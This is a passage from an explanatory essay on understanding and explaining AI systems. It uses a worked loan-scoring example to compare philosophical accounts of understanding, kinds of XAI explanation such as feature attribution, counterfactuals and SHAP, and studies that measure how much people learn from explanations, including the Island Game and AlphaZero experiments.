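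### Only evidence of an inner state?

Speith and colleagues are answering the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who thinks such abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than what interpretability consists in. The same could be true of understanding. Suppose Maria understands the formula perfectly and then has a stroke that leaves her unable to speak or write. She can no longer explain anything, but it would be strange to say she has stopped understanding her refusal.

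Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture the whole concept. They reply that in practice the outward abilities are often needed anyway, since a supervisor who understands a system but can't act on it or tell anyone isn't supervising it. This is true, but it concerns oversight rather than understanding. A better reply is that Maria still has the ability and has only lost the means of showing it. She can still imagine having no missed payments and follow the effect, which is the ability Grimm and Hills had in mind.

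The objection does show that something in the person must make the performance possible. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, combines the two sides by arguing that to understand why something is so, a person must both have an inner representation of a successful explanation and be able to form rational intentions with it in a range of conceivable conditions. This position seems the most defensible because it explains why a person's abilities tend to occur together, and we can apply it without guessing at inner states. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski, quoted by Páez, says that we judge whether an inner model is correct by what the person can do with it, "not the other way around".

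### The lookup table and the helpful assistant

Another objection is that people could get the abilities from an outside source and understand nothing. The lender could give Maria a table with its decision for every income and debt from 0 to 200 and for up to 12 missed payments. She could then predict the decision in any of those 525,213 cases. Or the lender could give her a chat assistant that correctly answers every question about the model.

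Speith and colleagues discuss people who leave the mental work to a reliable explanation tool and then repeat its output. They say this parroting isn't explaining, and suggest that experimenters detect it by asking people to reformulate the explanation or predict what happens in a range of changed cases. This works against someone who has memorised one explanation, but not against Maria's table, which also contains the changed cases.

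Maria can't rely on the table once the model changes. If the lender reduces the penalty for a missed payment from 6 points to 5, a large part of the table may be wrong, and she won't know which part. Someone who knows the formula can recalculate her score as 40 − 10 − 10 = 20. The table also doesn't help her assess decisions, because nothing in it shows whether they rest on a sensible criterion. So it provides one ability over a fixed range of cases, and this is probably as much understanding as we should credit to someone who has only the table.

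The assistant is harder to dismiss because it can handle a new formula and discuss the criteria. Buschmeier and colleagues count the use of outside resources, including chatbots, as part of enabledness. They measure the depth of enabledness by how flexibly a person chooses and uses those resources, and argue that nobody reaches the deepest form without some comprehension, because people have to know what to ask. This seems right. An accountant who adds up a balance sheet with a calculator can still understand it, because she knows what to enter and would notice if the total were absurd. If Maria can't tell a good answer from a bad one, she doesn't yet have the understanding herself, and she will succeed only as long as the assistant is right.

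### Four people who each have a part

The accounts agree about Maria when she knows the whole formula and can use it, but they disagree about a person who has only some of the knowledge and abilities that usually go together.

The first person is an applicant who can recite the formula, the cut-off and the exception word for word, but has no idea whether someone with an income of 50 and no debts or missed payments would get the loan. For Hills and de Regt, he doesn't understand the system, though he might if understanding were just knowing true statements about causes. Speith and colleagues would say he can't even explain it, since he is only parroting. Buschmeier and colleagues describe inert knowledge, which people have but don't use when they need it, and which looks similar from outside. A hint could distinguish the two. If he answers correctly once someone suggests that he try the formula,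 his knowledge was inert, but if the hint means nothing to him, he had only learned the words.

A loan officer who has worked with the model for years might predict its decisions very well but be unable to give a single reason for her predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions people who can tell the sex of a chick without being able to say how. Many philosophers would call this knowledge, but Linda Zagzebski links understanding to the ability to state reasons. Grimm disagrees and allows that people can understand something without being able to explain it. Research by the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow, which Buschmeier and colleagues cite, gives him some support. Some learners who failed at mathematical problems and couldn't explain their attempts made gestures that conveyed information relevant to the correct solution. These learners were more likely to benefit from further teaching.

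Páez would say the officer has functional understanding, meaning she knows what the model is for and which inputs go with which outputs. He thinks this isn't enough, because patterns in past cases may not hold in future ones. If the officer has seen only applicants with incomes below 60, she will predict the wrong output for Maria's brother, with no warning. Understanding how the model behaves in familiar cases helps her spot an odd score, but it doesn't enable her to tell Maria why the lender refused her.

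Machine learning engineers can often alter a system without being able to predict what it will do. Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a neural network that refuses too many young applicants. An engineer retrains it on additional examples, and the refusals fall to the level she wanted, but she still can't say what it will do with the next application. Speith and colleagues allow for someone to have an ability higher in their pyramid without one lower down, as she does. But if she got the result on purpose, and not by trying things until a number looked right, she must have foreseen at least the general effect of her change. She can't foresee the individual outputs or the side effects, such as the network becoming harsher on applicants over 60. So she understands one way of controlling the network, but she should test it again after every change.

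The last person has a true explanation by luck. Suppose Maria's neighbour guesses that her missed payments lowered her score more than her debt did. He is right, and the difference is 2 points. But if he is asked a few more questions, he won't be able to explain any further, and Speith and colleagues would not count his guess as a prediction.

Cases where a source is right by luck are more difficult than lucky guesses. Suppose that a prankster makes up a formula, posts it online as the lender's, and by chance gets everything right. Maria studies it and can now predict, explain and intervene as well as anyone. Kvanvig would probably say that she understands the model. He gives the example of a reader whose dyslexia turns the false statements in a history book into true ones. He thinks the reader understands if her grasp is accurate and fits her evidence, however unreliable the source. Grimm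 (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck can undo understanding just as it undoes knowledge. Duncan Pritchard takes a middle position. He thinks people can understand why their house burned down if they happen to ask the only honest witness among many liars, but not if the story they heard was a lie that turned out to be true. On his view, Maria would not understand the model.

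Maria would pass any test of what she can do with the present formula, so no such test would settle whether she understands the model. On an account based purely on abilities, she does. The critics are right that she lacks something, but it may be better described as justification. She has no good grounds for relying on the formula, and if the lender changes it, the prankster's page won't change with it.

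### How much is enough

On all these accounts, understanding comes in degrees. Speith and colleagues say that, other things being equal, a person who has one of the abilities to a higher degree understands more. But other things often aren't equal. The loan officer may predict better than an auditor who assesses better, and there is no common scale for comparing the two abilities. We can say that one person understands a system more than another when she is at least as good in every respect and better in some. In other cases, ranking them requires deciding which abilities matter most, and a single score for understanding would hide that decision.

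This makes it hard to say how much understanding is "enough" without saying what it is for. Speith and colleagues criticise the proposal for the EU's AI Act for requiring "sufficient understanding" without reflecting how much the need varies with the person, the aspect of the system and the goal. Fleisher's definition of an interpretable model, as one a person can understand "to a sufficient degree", has the same gap. Buschmeier and colleagues add that deep understanding has no fixed definition either, because what counts as deep changes with the goal. They also say that people often want only a single fact or action and find a long explanation annoying.

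Suppose a loan officer knows everything about the model except the exception at 60. Of 400 applications in a month, she predicts 390 correctly. The ten she gets wrong all come from well-paid people with large debts, whom she expects the model to refuse. That accuracy of 97.5 per cent may be enough for her to notice when an ordinary applicant's score looks odd. The same knowledge is useless to an auditor who has to find out whether the model favours the well-paid, because those ten cases are the ones the auditor needs to find. A standard for enough understanding therefore has to specify the ability, the cases it must cover and how often a person may be wrong. It should also take into account how much harm the mistakes do, which people can reasonably disagree about.

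If the purpose sets the standard, one might ask why we need understanding at all. Krishnan recommends pursuing the goals directly. If we want fair lending, we can check whether the lending is fair without first agreeing on what it is to understand a model. Speith and colleagues reply that different goals require the same few abilities, and that even when a system meets every technical requirement, people may need to find out that it does. Krishnan has a point about some goals. A regulator could establish from the records of decisions that the model treats men and women alike, and Maria would benefit without understanding anything. But those statistics won't reveal an error in her own file, such as a car loan she has already paid off. Somebody has to look at her case and be able to tell that the recorded debt is wrong and that it is why she didn't get the loan.

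## What an explanation is and how it produces understanding

People usually learn why a system did something when someone explains it to them. The word "explanation" can mean the letter the lender sends Maria, the conversation in which a loan officer goes through it with her, or the understanding she has at the end. She could receive a flawless letter and never read it, or have the conversation and understand no more than she did before.

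### The letter, the conversation and the result

The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give someone information about its causal history. Miller (2017) starts from this idea in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. He distinguishes three parts of explanation: the mental work of finding causes and choosing among them, the product, which is the information itself, and the social process of passing that knowledge on. The social process usually aims at the hearer's understanding, but the product can exist without that understanding.

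For this reason, Miller doesn't count a program as explaining when it extracts and displays a chain of causes. Viewers might construct their own explanation from the display, but he thinks it unreasonable to expect this of lay users. He says much of the research on explainable AI deals only with finding the causes, which is often the easiest part. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) go further and write that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction", because it depends on what the hearer needs, knows and wants to achieve.

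*Unifying VXAI* (2025) uses "explanation" more loosely, for a two-stage process in which a method generates facts about how the model decided and a person then interprets them. Engineers can therefore check the facts before any user sees them. Hoffman and colleagues also allow for judging an explanation by its clarity and precision, without testing it on users, and call the result its goodness. They distinguish this from satisfaction, which is how far users feel that they understand. Neither is the same as understanding, and *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) warns that people tend to accept even weak explanations if they have the right form.

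### From information to understanding to goals

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, describe how an explanation could benefit people. People engage with the explanatory information a method provides and come to understand the system better. Their understanding then affects how far they get what they want, such as fair treatment or a usable tool. Hoffman and colleagues give a similar account for people who work with AI. Instruction gives users a first mental model, or picture of how the system works. Explanations and experience refine this picture, which should help users perform better and trust the system to the right degree.

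In Maria's case, the lender's software calculates how much each input contributed to her score, and the lender sends her the figures in a letter. She notices that the debt of 20 includes a car loan she has paid off, and she gets the decision corrected. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The figures may be right but the letter unreadable, or Maria may understand the letter but find that the lender has nobody who handles complaints.

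Readers can also take different things from the same letter, depending on what they want. According to Langer and colleagues, someone worried about fairness will look for signs of bias, while someone who wants a more accurate system will look for ways to improve its performance. Stress may reduce how much any reader takes in.

More understanding doesn't always help people reach their goals, either. Learning that a system is unfair doesn't make it fairer unless somebody acts, and learning when a system fails may lower a person's trust in it. In an earlier study by Langer and others, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but made participants less willing to accept it.

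There is little evidence for the whole chain. Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications claiming that explainability serves some goal, but most only asserted it. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) therefore sorts tests by whether they examine the information, the understanding or the goals. If the lender starts sending letters and no more errors are discovered than before, it needs separate tests to find out whether the letters were wrong, the applicants misread them or the complaints had no effect.

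### Why this and not that

In his influential account, *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact the questioner wants a reason for. The contrast class is the set of alternatives she has in mind, including the topic itself. The relevance relation determines what sort of reason she is asking for. The words of the question often express only the topic, so the hearer has to work out the rest from context.

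The contrast can change the answer completely. Suppose Maria's cousin has the same income and debt but no missed payments, so he scored 30 and got a loan. If Maria asks why the lender refused her and not him, the answer is her two missed payments, and her debt is irrelevant. Now suppose the lender approved Maria a year ago, when she had the same income and missed payments but a debt of only 4, so she scored 40 − 2 − 12 = 26. If she asks why it refused her this time, the answer is the 16 she has borrowed since, and her missed payments are irrelevant. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* says roughly that an explanation shows what picked out the actual fact from among the alternatives.

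Van Fraassen illustrates differences in relevance with a story in which a guest at a French country house asks why the tower has to cast such a long shadow on the terrace. His host replies that he chose the tower's height in memory of Marie Antoinette, and that the height determines the shadow's length. Later a maid tells the guest that the host had murdered a woman he loved, and built the tower tall enough that at every sunset its shadow would reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. The maid reverses the host's explanation by using the shadow he wanted to explain the tower's height.

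Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation. Without a restriction, an astrological answer would explain Maria's refusal to anyone who asked for astrological reasons. This is a serious gap in a general theory, but for AI systems an obvious first step toward filling it is to require that any answer about why a system produced an output cite something the output depended on.

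Others doubt that the contrast adds much. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) argues that, properly understood, "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" can have equivalent readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* point out that an explanation may seem to depend on context only because the question left something unstated. This seems right in Maria's case. Once she says she is comparing herself with her cousin, the formula and the two files determine which answer is correct, regardless of what she or the lender would prefer.

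### What people expect from an explanation

Miller's survey supports the idea of contrast with evidence about ordinary people. They mostly ask why about things that surprised them, and the alternative they have in mind, which Miller calls the foil, is usually the outcome they expected. A question with a foil is also easier to answer. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. To show why it labelled one a beetle and not a spider, the explanation only has to mention that the animal has six legs. Without a foil, the explanation would also have to mention its eyes, wings and lack of a stinger, because bees and flies have six legs too. People often just ask "why?", which is difficult for designers because the program then has to infer the foil.

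People also expect an explanation to select from an event's causes, and rarely want the complete cause. A formal definition of causation doesn't make that selection. Miller recommends Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, under which a set of facts caused an outcome if, roughly, the facts and the outcome are real, the outcome wouldn't have happened had the facts been suitably different, and the set includes nothing superfluous. A different value for Maria's income, debt or missed payments would have got her the loan, so by this test each of them caused the refusal. Whoever writes her letter still has to decide which of them to mention.

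According to Miller, statistics alone tend not to satisfy people. If Maria learns that applicants with two missed payments often default, she will probably find this unsatisfying unless she also learns why they default.

Finally, explanations are part of a conversation, and the explainer adapts to what the hearer seems to believe. Mueller and colleagues connect this with Paul Grice's maxims, the norms of quality, quantity, relation and manner that people expect each other to follow when they talk. Explaining too much can therefore mislead. If an officer carefully explains to Maria what a debt is, she may wonder whether she has misunderstood the word.

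Miller limits his survey to everyday explanations of particular events, so his findings suit Maria better than an auditor, who wants to know how the model behaves in general and may have no foil in mind. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers he discusses, deny that every why-question has a hidden contrast, since people sometimes just want to know how a fact fits into the world. An explanation that meets people's expectations also isn't necessarily good for them. Miller notes that the explainer may want to win trust while the hearer wants to understand. A lender could satisfy Maria with a convincing account that has little to do with her score.

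### Six kinds of explanation and the questions they answer

Researchers have developed many methods for explaining AI systems. Most of their results belong to one of six kinds:

| Kind | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | In which cases will the result be the same? | What happens in cases outside the rule |
| Feature attribution | How far did each input move the output from a baseline? | Which changes would reverse the decision |
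| Counterfactual | What change in the input would have changed the output? | How the system treats other cases, and whether the person can make the change |
| Similar case | What happened to someone like me? | Which similarities mattered to the result |
| Concept-based explanation | Does the output depend on something people have a word for? | The influence of concepts that nobody tested |
| Self-explanation | What reasons can the system put into words? | Whether those reasons produced the answer |

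One rule that covers Maria is that the lender refuses everyone with an income of 46 or less, a debt of 20 or more and at least two missed payments. The rule is correct, since even the strongest applicant it covers scores only 46 − 10 − 12 = 24. Maria can use it to predict that a colleague with an income of 45, a debt of 30 and three missed payments won't get a loan. But she can't use it to predict the result for someone with a debt of 15, because the rule doesn't cover them. Falling outside the rule doesn't guarantee approval either. The lender would still refuse Maria if she had missed only one payment.

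A feature attribution divides the difference between Maria's score and some baseline among her inputs. Take an average applicant as the baseline, with an income of 45, a debt of 10 and 0.5 missed payments, who scores 45 − 5 − 3 = 37. For a weighted sum, the share of each input is its weight times the difference between Maria's figure and the average:

- income: 1 × (40 − 45) = −5
- debt: −0.5 × (20 − 10) = −5
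- missed payments: −6 × (2 − 0.5) = −9

The shares add up to −19, the difference between Maria's score of 18 and the average applicant's 37. But they depend on the baseline. Compared with an applicant whose figures are all zero, Maria gets +40 for income, −10 for debt and −12 for missed payments, so her income now counts in her favour. The baseline works like a foil, and the average applicant may be the wrong foil for Maria, because she needed 25 points, not 37.

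Attributions are harder to define when inputs interact, as income and debt do for Maria's brother. He earns 70, owes 100, has no missed payments and scores 70. We can turn the average applicant into him one input at a time. If we change the debt first, the score falls by 45, and changing the income then raises it by 75. If we change the income first, the score rises by 30, and changing the debt then makes no difference, because the formula doesn't use debt when income is above 60. A widely used family of methods, including SHAP, averages each input's effect over all possible orders. The brother gets +52.5 for income, −22.5 for debt and +3 for missed payments, which add up to the correct total of 33. Yet his debt gets a large negative share of a score that was calculated without it, because the method also uses the scores of imaginary applicants who fall between the average one and him.

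A counterfactual explanation of Maria's refusal is that she would have got the loan with an income of 47, a debt of 6, or no missed payments. One fewer missed payment would have given her only 24, so the explanation corrects her if she concluded that one fewer would be enough, as she might from the large share missed payments have in the attributions, the largest of any factor. She can also infer from the income and debt figures that 7 more income is worth as much as 14 less debt, but not that debt stops counting above 60.

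Programs find counterfactuals by searching for small changes to the input that reverse the output, and their designers have to decide what counts as small. There is no neutral way to compare earning 7,000 more with owing 14,000 less. Some changes are also impossible, since Maria can't go back and make a payment on time. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) says that people often confuse counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones, which clarify the difference between two outcomes. The two kinds are harder to tell apart when the decision is yes or no. If the lender could also refer applicants to an officer, "Why refusal and not referral?" would be a different question from "What would have changed the result?"

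These calculations are exact for the loan formula. For systems that nobody can read, developers use post hoc methods. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) divides these into methods that use only a system's inputs and outputs and methods that examine its internal structure.

The lender could also show Maria a similar applicant it refused, such as one with an income of 41, a debt of 22, two missed payments and the same score of 18. This might reassure her that the lender treats people consistently. But she wouldn't learn which similarities mattered, and the other applicant's file played no part in her score.

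Concept-based explanations are useful when single inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing to people. For example, a researcher studying a neural network that scores scanned bank statements could collect statements from people with steady earnings and from people with irregular ones, and find out how the network's internal values differ between the two groups. She could then shift the values in the direction of that difference and see whether the score changes. If it does, the network probably responds to something like irregular earnings. She can discover this only if she first thinks of irregular earnings as a concept to test.

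Self-explanations, the accounts that language models give of their own answers, suit conversation best because a user can ask why the model gave one answer rather than another, ask a follow-up question or request a shorter version. But a self-explanation might be only a justification, which Miller distinguishes from an explanation. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how it came about.

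Only trials can show which kinds help people without technical training. People also have questions that none of the six kinds is designed to answer. Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that lead users to seek explanations, including "How much effort will this take?" and "What do I do if it gets it wrong?"

### When people ask for an explanation

In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) dispute an assumption researchers often make, that people want explanations and will use them. They draw on a theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein. According to the theory, people seek information they expect will help them act, feel better or understand the world better. They avoid information they expect to do the opposite, and ignore information they expect to have no effect.

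These expectations can be wrong. Maria might leave the letter unopened because she dreads bad news, when reading it would have let her spot the error in her debt. Another applicant might keep asking for more reasons because he believes they will help him reverse the decision, when nothing he can do would change it. A loan officer who finds the model reliable may see no point in asking for reasons. Beretta and Rinzivillo also describe an AI agent that explains every step of a task, until its user is too busy reading to finish the work. Their position paper reports no experiment, so these are predictions from general psychology about how people will treat explanations of AI.

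Whether people ask for an explanation, and whether it affects them, may depend on the outcome. Langer and colleagues report that people are more likely to ask for information after an unfavourable outcome. They also cite a study by Kizilcec in which explanatory information affected how fair a process seemed only when the outcome violated people's expectations. If so, giving explanations only on request could leave the exception for high earners unnoticed for years, because Maria's brother, who got his loan, has little reason to ask why.

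The questions people ask about an AI system depend on the risks they see in it. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people from a job agency and an apartment complex where most residents were retired. Each had to decide whether to adopt an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for elderly care. They could question a researcher about the system in two 15-minute rounds, the second with a list of sample questions. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind using the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked.

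The study borrows an example to show how much such questions differ. An alarm clock buzzes because a circuit has closed, because its function is to wake its owner at a set time, and because the owner wants enough time before work. An applicant who distrusts the lender may be asking for the third kind of answer, but the list of attributions she gets is closer to the first.

Participants also didn't try to fill every gap in their understanding. Schmude and colleagues describe how people can leave a gap to someone with the relevant expertise or decide it doesn't matter. This is often sensible, since nobody has time to understand everything, but it requires knowing which gaps are harmless. Participants became more confident after the explanations but had difficulty judging how well they understood.

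### Understanding that nobody explained

People can also come to understand something without anyone explaining it to them. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who classified kinds of transparency) wrote that he had not properly understood why planets sometimes seem to move backwards until he saw it demonstrated in a planetarium. He argued that someone could gain understanding this way without being able to put it into words. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, maintains that scientific understanding always consists in grasping a correct explanation.

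The two views conflict less if we distinguish the senses of "explanation". Strevens requires a person to grasp the explanation, but not to have been given it by someone else. Maria could work out the loan formula herself and grasp the same information an officer would have told her. Zagzebski and Grimm still disagree about whether people can understand something without being able to state reasons.

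Some people prefer to learn this way. Adenuga and Dodge cite research on learning styles that distinguishes people who learn by tinkering with technology from people who learn by following a process, and they recommend giving tinkerers controls with visible effects. Suppose the lender had a web page where Maria could try different figures and see only "approved" or "refused". She already knows that a debt of 20 is refused, and one try shows her that a debt of 0 is approved. By repeatedly testing a value halfway between the highest debt approved and the lowest refused, she would need at most five more tries to find that 6 is the largest whole number that gets approval. She would then know one of the counterfactuals above without anyone explaining it to her.

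This works only if the controls actually affect the algorithm. Adenuga and Dodge suggest that designers might sometimes add controls that have no effect, like some elevator buttons, to make users feel more in charge. They would allow this only where little is at stake and only as a supplement to real control. Even then, a fake control could give a tinkerer a false mental model, because she learns from what seems to happen when she uses it.

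People can learn how a system behaves by pooling their observations. When the grocery delivery service Shipt switched from a pay formula that its workers could understand to an opaque algorithm, workers anonymously contributed screenshots of their pay histories to a tool called the Shipt Calculator. The tool combined these records to show them how their pay had changed, which no single worker could have established for the group. They could then dispute the change without knowing the new formula, though they still had to ask the company why it had made the change.

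## Testing understanding by what people can do

If understanding an AI system consists largely of abilities, experimenters can test that understanding much as teachers test pupils. They let people study material about the system, then take the material away and give them new problems to solve. In 1988, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie included a test of this kind in his criteria for machine learning.

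### Michie's criteria and a score for comprehensibility

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes Michie's three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who have studied only the data.

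A neural network that gets better at spotting bad loans as the lender adds records meets the weak criterion, and a program that prints out the loan formula meets the strong one. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, the program would have to make loan officers better at judging new applicants than officers who had only read past borrowers' files. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* that these criteria rank programs by intelligibility, not intelligence. On their reading, a program can work in any way internally, provided it can explain how and why it reached its results in a way people can understand.

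Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to show that a program met the ultra-strong criterion, and thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a measure of comprehension. They took their measure from school reading tests, in which children read a passage and answer questions about it. The comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S is

C(S, P) = the average, over the people in S, of the share of new cases each one classifies correctly

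The people study P briefly and can't look at it again, and the experimenter draws the new cases at random. Suppose 20 applicants read the loan formula for five minutes, hand it back, and then each predict the lender's decision on each of ten new people. If they get 160 of the 200 answers right, the formula's comprehensibility for this group is 0.8. Loan officers might score 0.95 on the same formula.

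The group first tried the measure on 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a language in which programs are written as logical rules. The students read short programs that defined family relationships and answered seven questions about each. Students who took longer tended to score lower, while those who could name the relationship a program defined scored higher. On the hardest program, which defined "ancestor", students who named the relationship correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, and those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. Recognising the relationship may have helped students answer the questions, but answering the questions may also have helped them recognise it.

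To test Michie's ultra-strong criterion, researchers gave 43 students an invented chemistry problem. The students saw how some substances were linked to others, along with a few results showing which pairs were "exothermic". The hidden rule was that a pair was exothermic if the first substance was linked to a third substance that was linked to the second, which is the same structure as "grandparent". A program called Metagol had worked out this rule from the same results.

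One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got it right. The 21 who did not find the rule averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After they read the machine's rule, their average on a similar test rose to 5.24. Practice alone could have produced some of that rise, but a second group of 21 students, who did an unrelated task before reading the rule, averaged 4.33 without having taken the test before. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that trying to find the rule first made it easier to use.

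The low starting score is a little odd, because five of the seven questions were yes-or-no and a student who guessed on those would average 2.5 correct. Many students probably left questions unanswered or chose "don't know", so some of the gain may have come from students being more willing to answer. Even so, the rule clearly helped. The result met Michie's criterion, but the students had a good background in logic, which makes them about the easiest audience for a logical rule. It is therefore weak evidence of how well Maria would understand the rule.

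### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, extended the measure to allow for bad outcomes. They define the effect of a machine's explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

The explanation is beneficial if the result is above zero and harmful if it is below. Even a true explanation can be harmful in this sense.

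The researchers began with noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect in three trials. Most adults already played well, and younger school pupils seemed overwhelmed by the information. So the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players compete for nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

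A program learned rules for winning, and the experimenters turned these into words and pictures. A player has a pair when she holds two territories in a winning line and the third is free. To win in two moves, she makes a move that leaves her with two pairs and her opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one pair. To win in three, she first makes a single pair, which the opponent has to block, and then makes the move that creates two.

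The main comparison involved 58 adults from an online crowdsourcing site. All of them took a test, practised on nine positions with the correct answers shown, and took another test. Half also saw the explanations during practice. For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in two, people who had seen them did better than those who hadn't. For wins in three, the two groups did equally well on the first test, but those who saw explanations did worse on the second test than on the first.

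Ai and colleagues account for this with what they call a cognitive window, an idea that descends from Michie's "human window" of 1982. An explanation has to satisfy two conditions to fall inside it:

- The rule must be small enough to learn. If the number of possible rules of that size is more than the learner can search through, the explanation does harm.
- The rule must save effort. If applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it, the explanation brings no benefit.

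The rule for winning in one move saves the player no effort, because she only has to see the winning territory. The rule for two moves is short and spares her from imagining the opponent's replies. The rule for three moves is too long, at seven clauses. In the count that Ai and colleagues use, each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32, so there are about a million possible rules with four clauses and 34 billion with seven. When participants described their strategies, those from the crowdsourcing site rarely got beyond the equivalent of two clauses, and a group of students rarely got beyond four. Someone who remembers only part of a long rule may follow that part and do worse than she would have using her own judgement.

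This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The limits of two and four clauses come from the same experiment that the window is supposed to explain, so the theory fits these results but has not yet predicted new ones. The 58 adults were also selected for their middling scores on the first test, and the student group was too small to show a clear effect. Still, applicants who were sent a lender's complete rules could conceivably be worse at predicting its decisions than if they had seen a few past cases.

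Teaching a long rule in stages may make it easier to understand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background how to merge two ordered rows of objects and how to sort a jumbled one. People sorted better if they learned merging first, and explanations helped them adapt their strategies. How well people understand a rule therefore depends on what they learned just before it, as well as on who they are and how long they study.

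### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The chemistry rule was new to the students, but an expert could have found it easily. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports a much harder test, of whether AlphaZero had learned chess concepts that people lack and whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn them. AlphaZero is a neural network program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

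They looked for these ideas in the numbers the network computes for each position. They defined a "concept" as a direction in the space of those numbers. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and searched for a direction along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. They preferred directions that involved as few of the network's units as possible.

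Most of the concepts this search finds are useless or already familiar. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and kept only the concepts it could learn. This removed 97.6 per cent of them. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because they were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

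The grandmasters got no names or descriptions for the concepts. Each one solved a set of puzzles, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Out of 12 puzzles in each round, one grandmaster went from 0 correct to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two.

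In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This lets White give up the queen later and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose the game if the black pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

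The study tested only four grandmasters, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the lesson may just have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. To rule this out, they would have needed a comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions. They made this comparison only for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

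The grandmasters seem to have learned something about chess from AlphaZero, but how much they learned about AlphaZero itself is less clear. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move. That move is usually the best one anyone knows, so the scoring can't distinguish getting better at chess from understanding AlphaZero better.

A loan officer who studies the formula and notices how heavily it penalises missed payments may get better at judging who will repay, which is knowledge about borrowers. Or she may get better at predicting the model's decisions, including its approval of high earners with heavy debts who then default, which is knowledge about the model. An experimenter can test the first by comparing her answers with what borrowers did, and the second by comparing them with what the model decided. Michie's ultra-strong criterion concerns the first kind of learning,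 which is what a scientist or a chess player mostly wants from a machine. People who supervise a system or contest its decisions need the second kind, especially in cases where the system is wrong.

### Two simulation tests

In the usual tests of learning about the machine, people predict what it will do. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and predicts the system's output. An officer given an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 30 and no missed payments should predict approval, since the score is 35. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees the system's output for one input and predicts its output for a changed version of that input. For example, Maria would predict whether the lender would still refuse her if she had missed one payment instead of two.

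To find out what an explanation contributes, experimenters run the test with and without it:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Without this subtraction, a high score might only show that the system is easy to predict. If the lender refuses 80 per cent of applicants, a person who always predicts refusal scores 0.8 but may understand nothing about the system.

An explanation can also give the answer away. If a letter about a new applicant mentions that his missed payments counted heavily against him, a reader can guess the outcome without knowing the formula. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal designed their tests to prevent this. In forward simulation, people saw explanations while they were learning about the model but not for the test cases. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an explanation of the original case only. The tests also included as many of the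 model's wrong outputs as right ones. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, for models that classified texts and models that used tables of data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME, a method of feature attribution, helped people predict the outputs of the models that used tables, and comparisons with typical examples helped in counterfactual simulation. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

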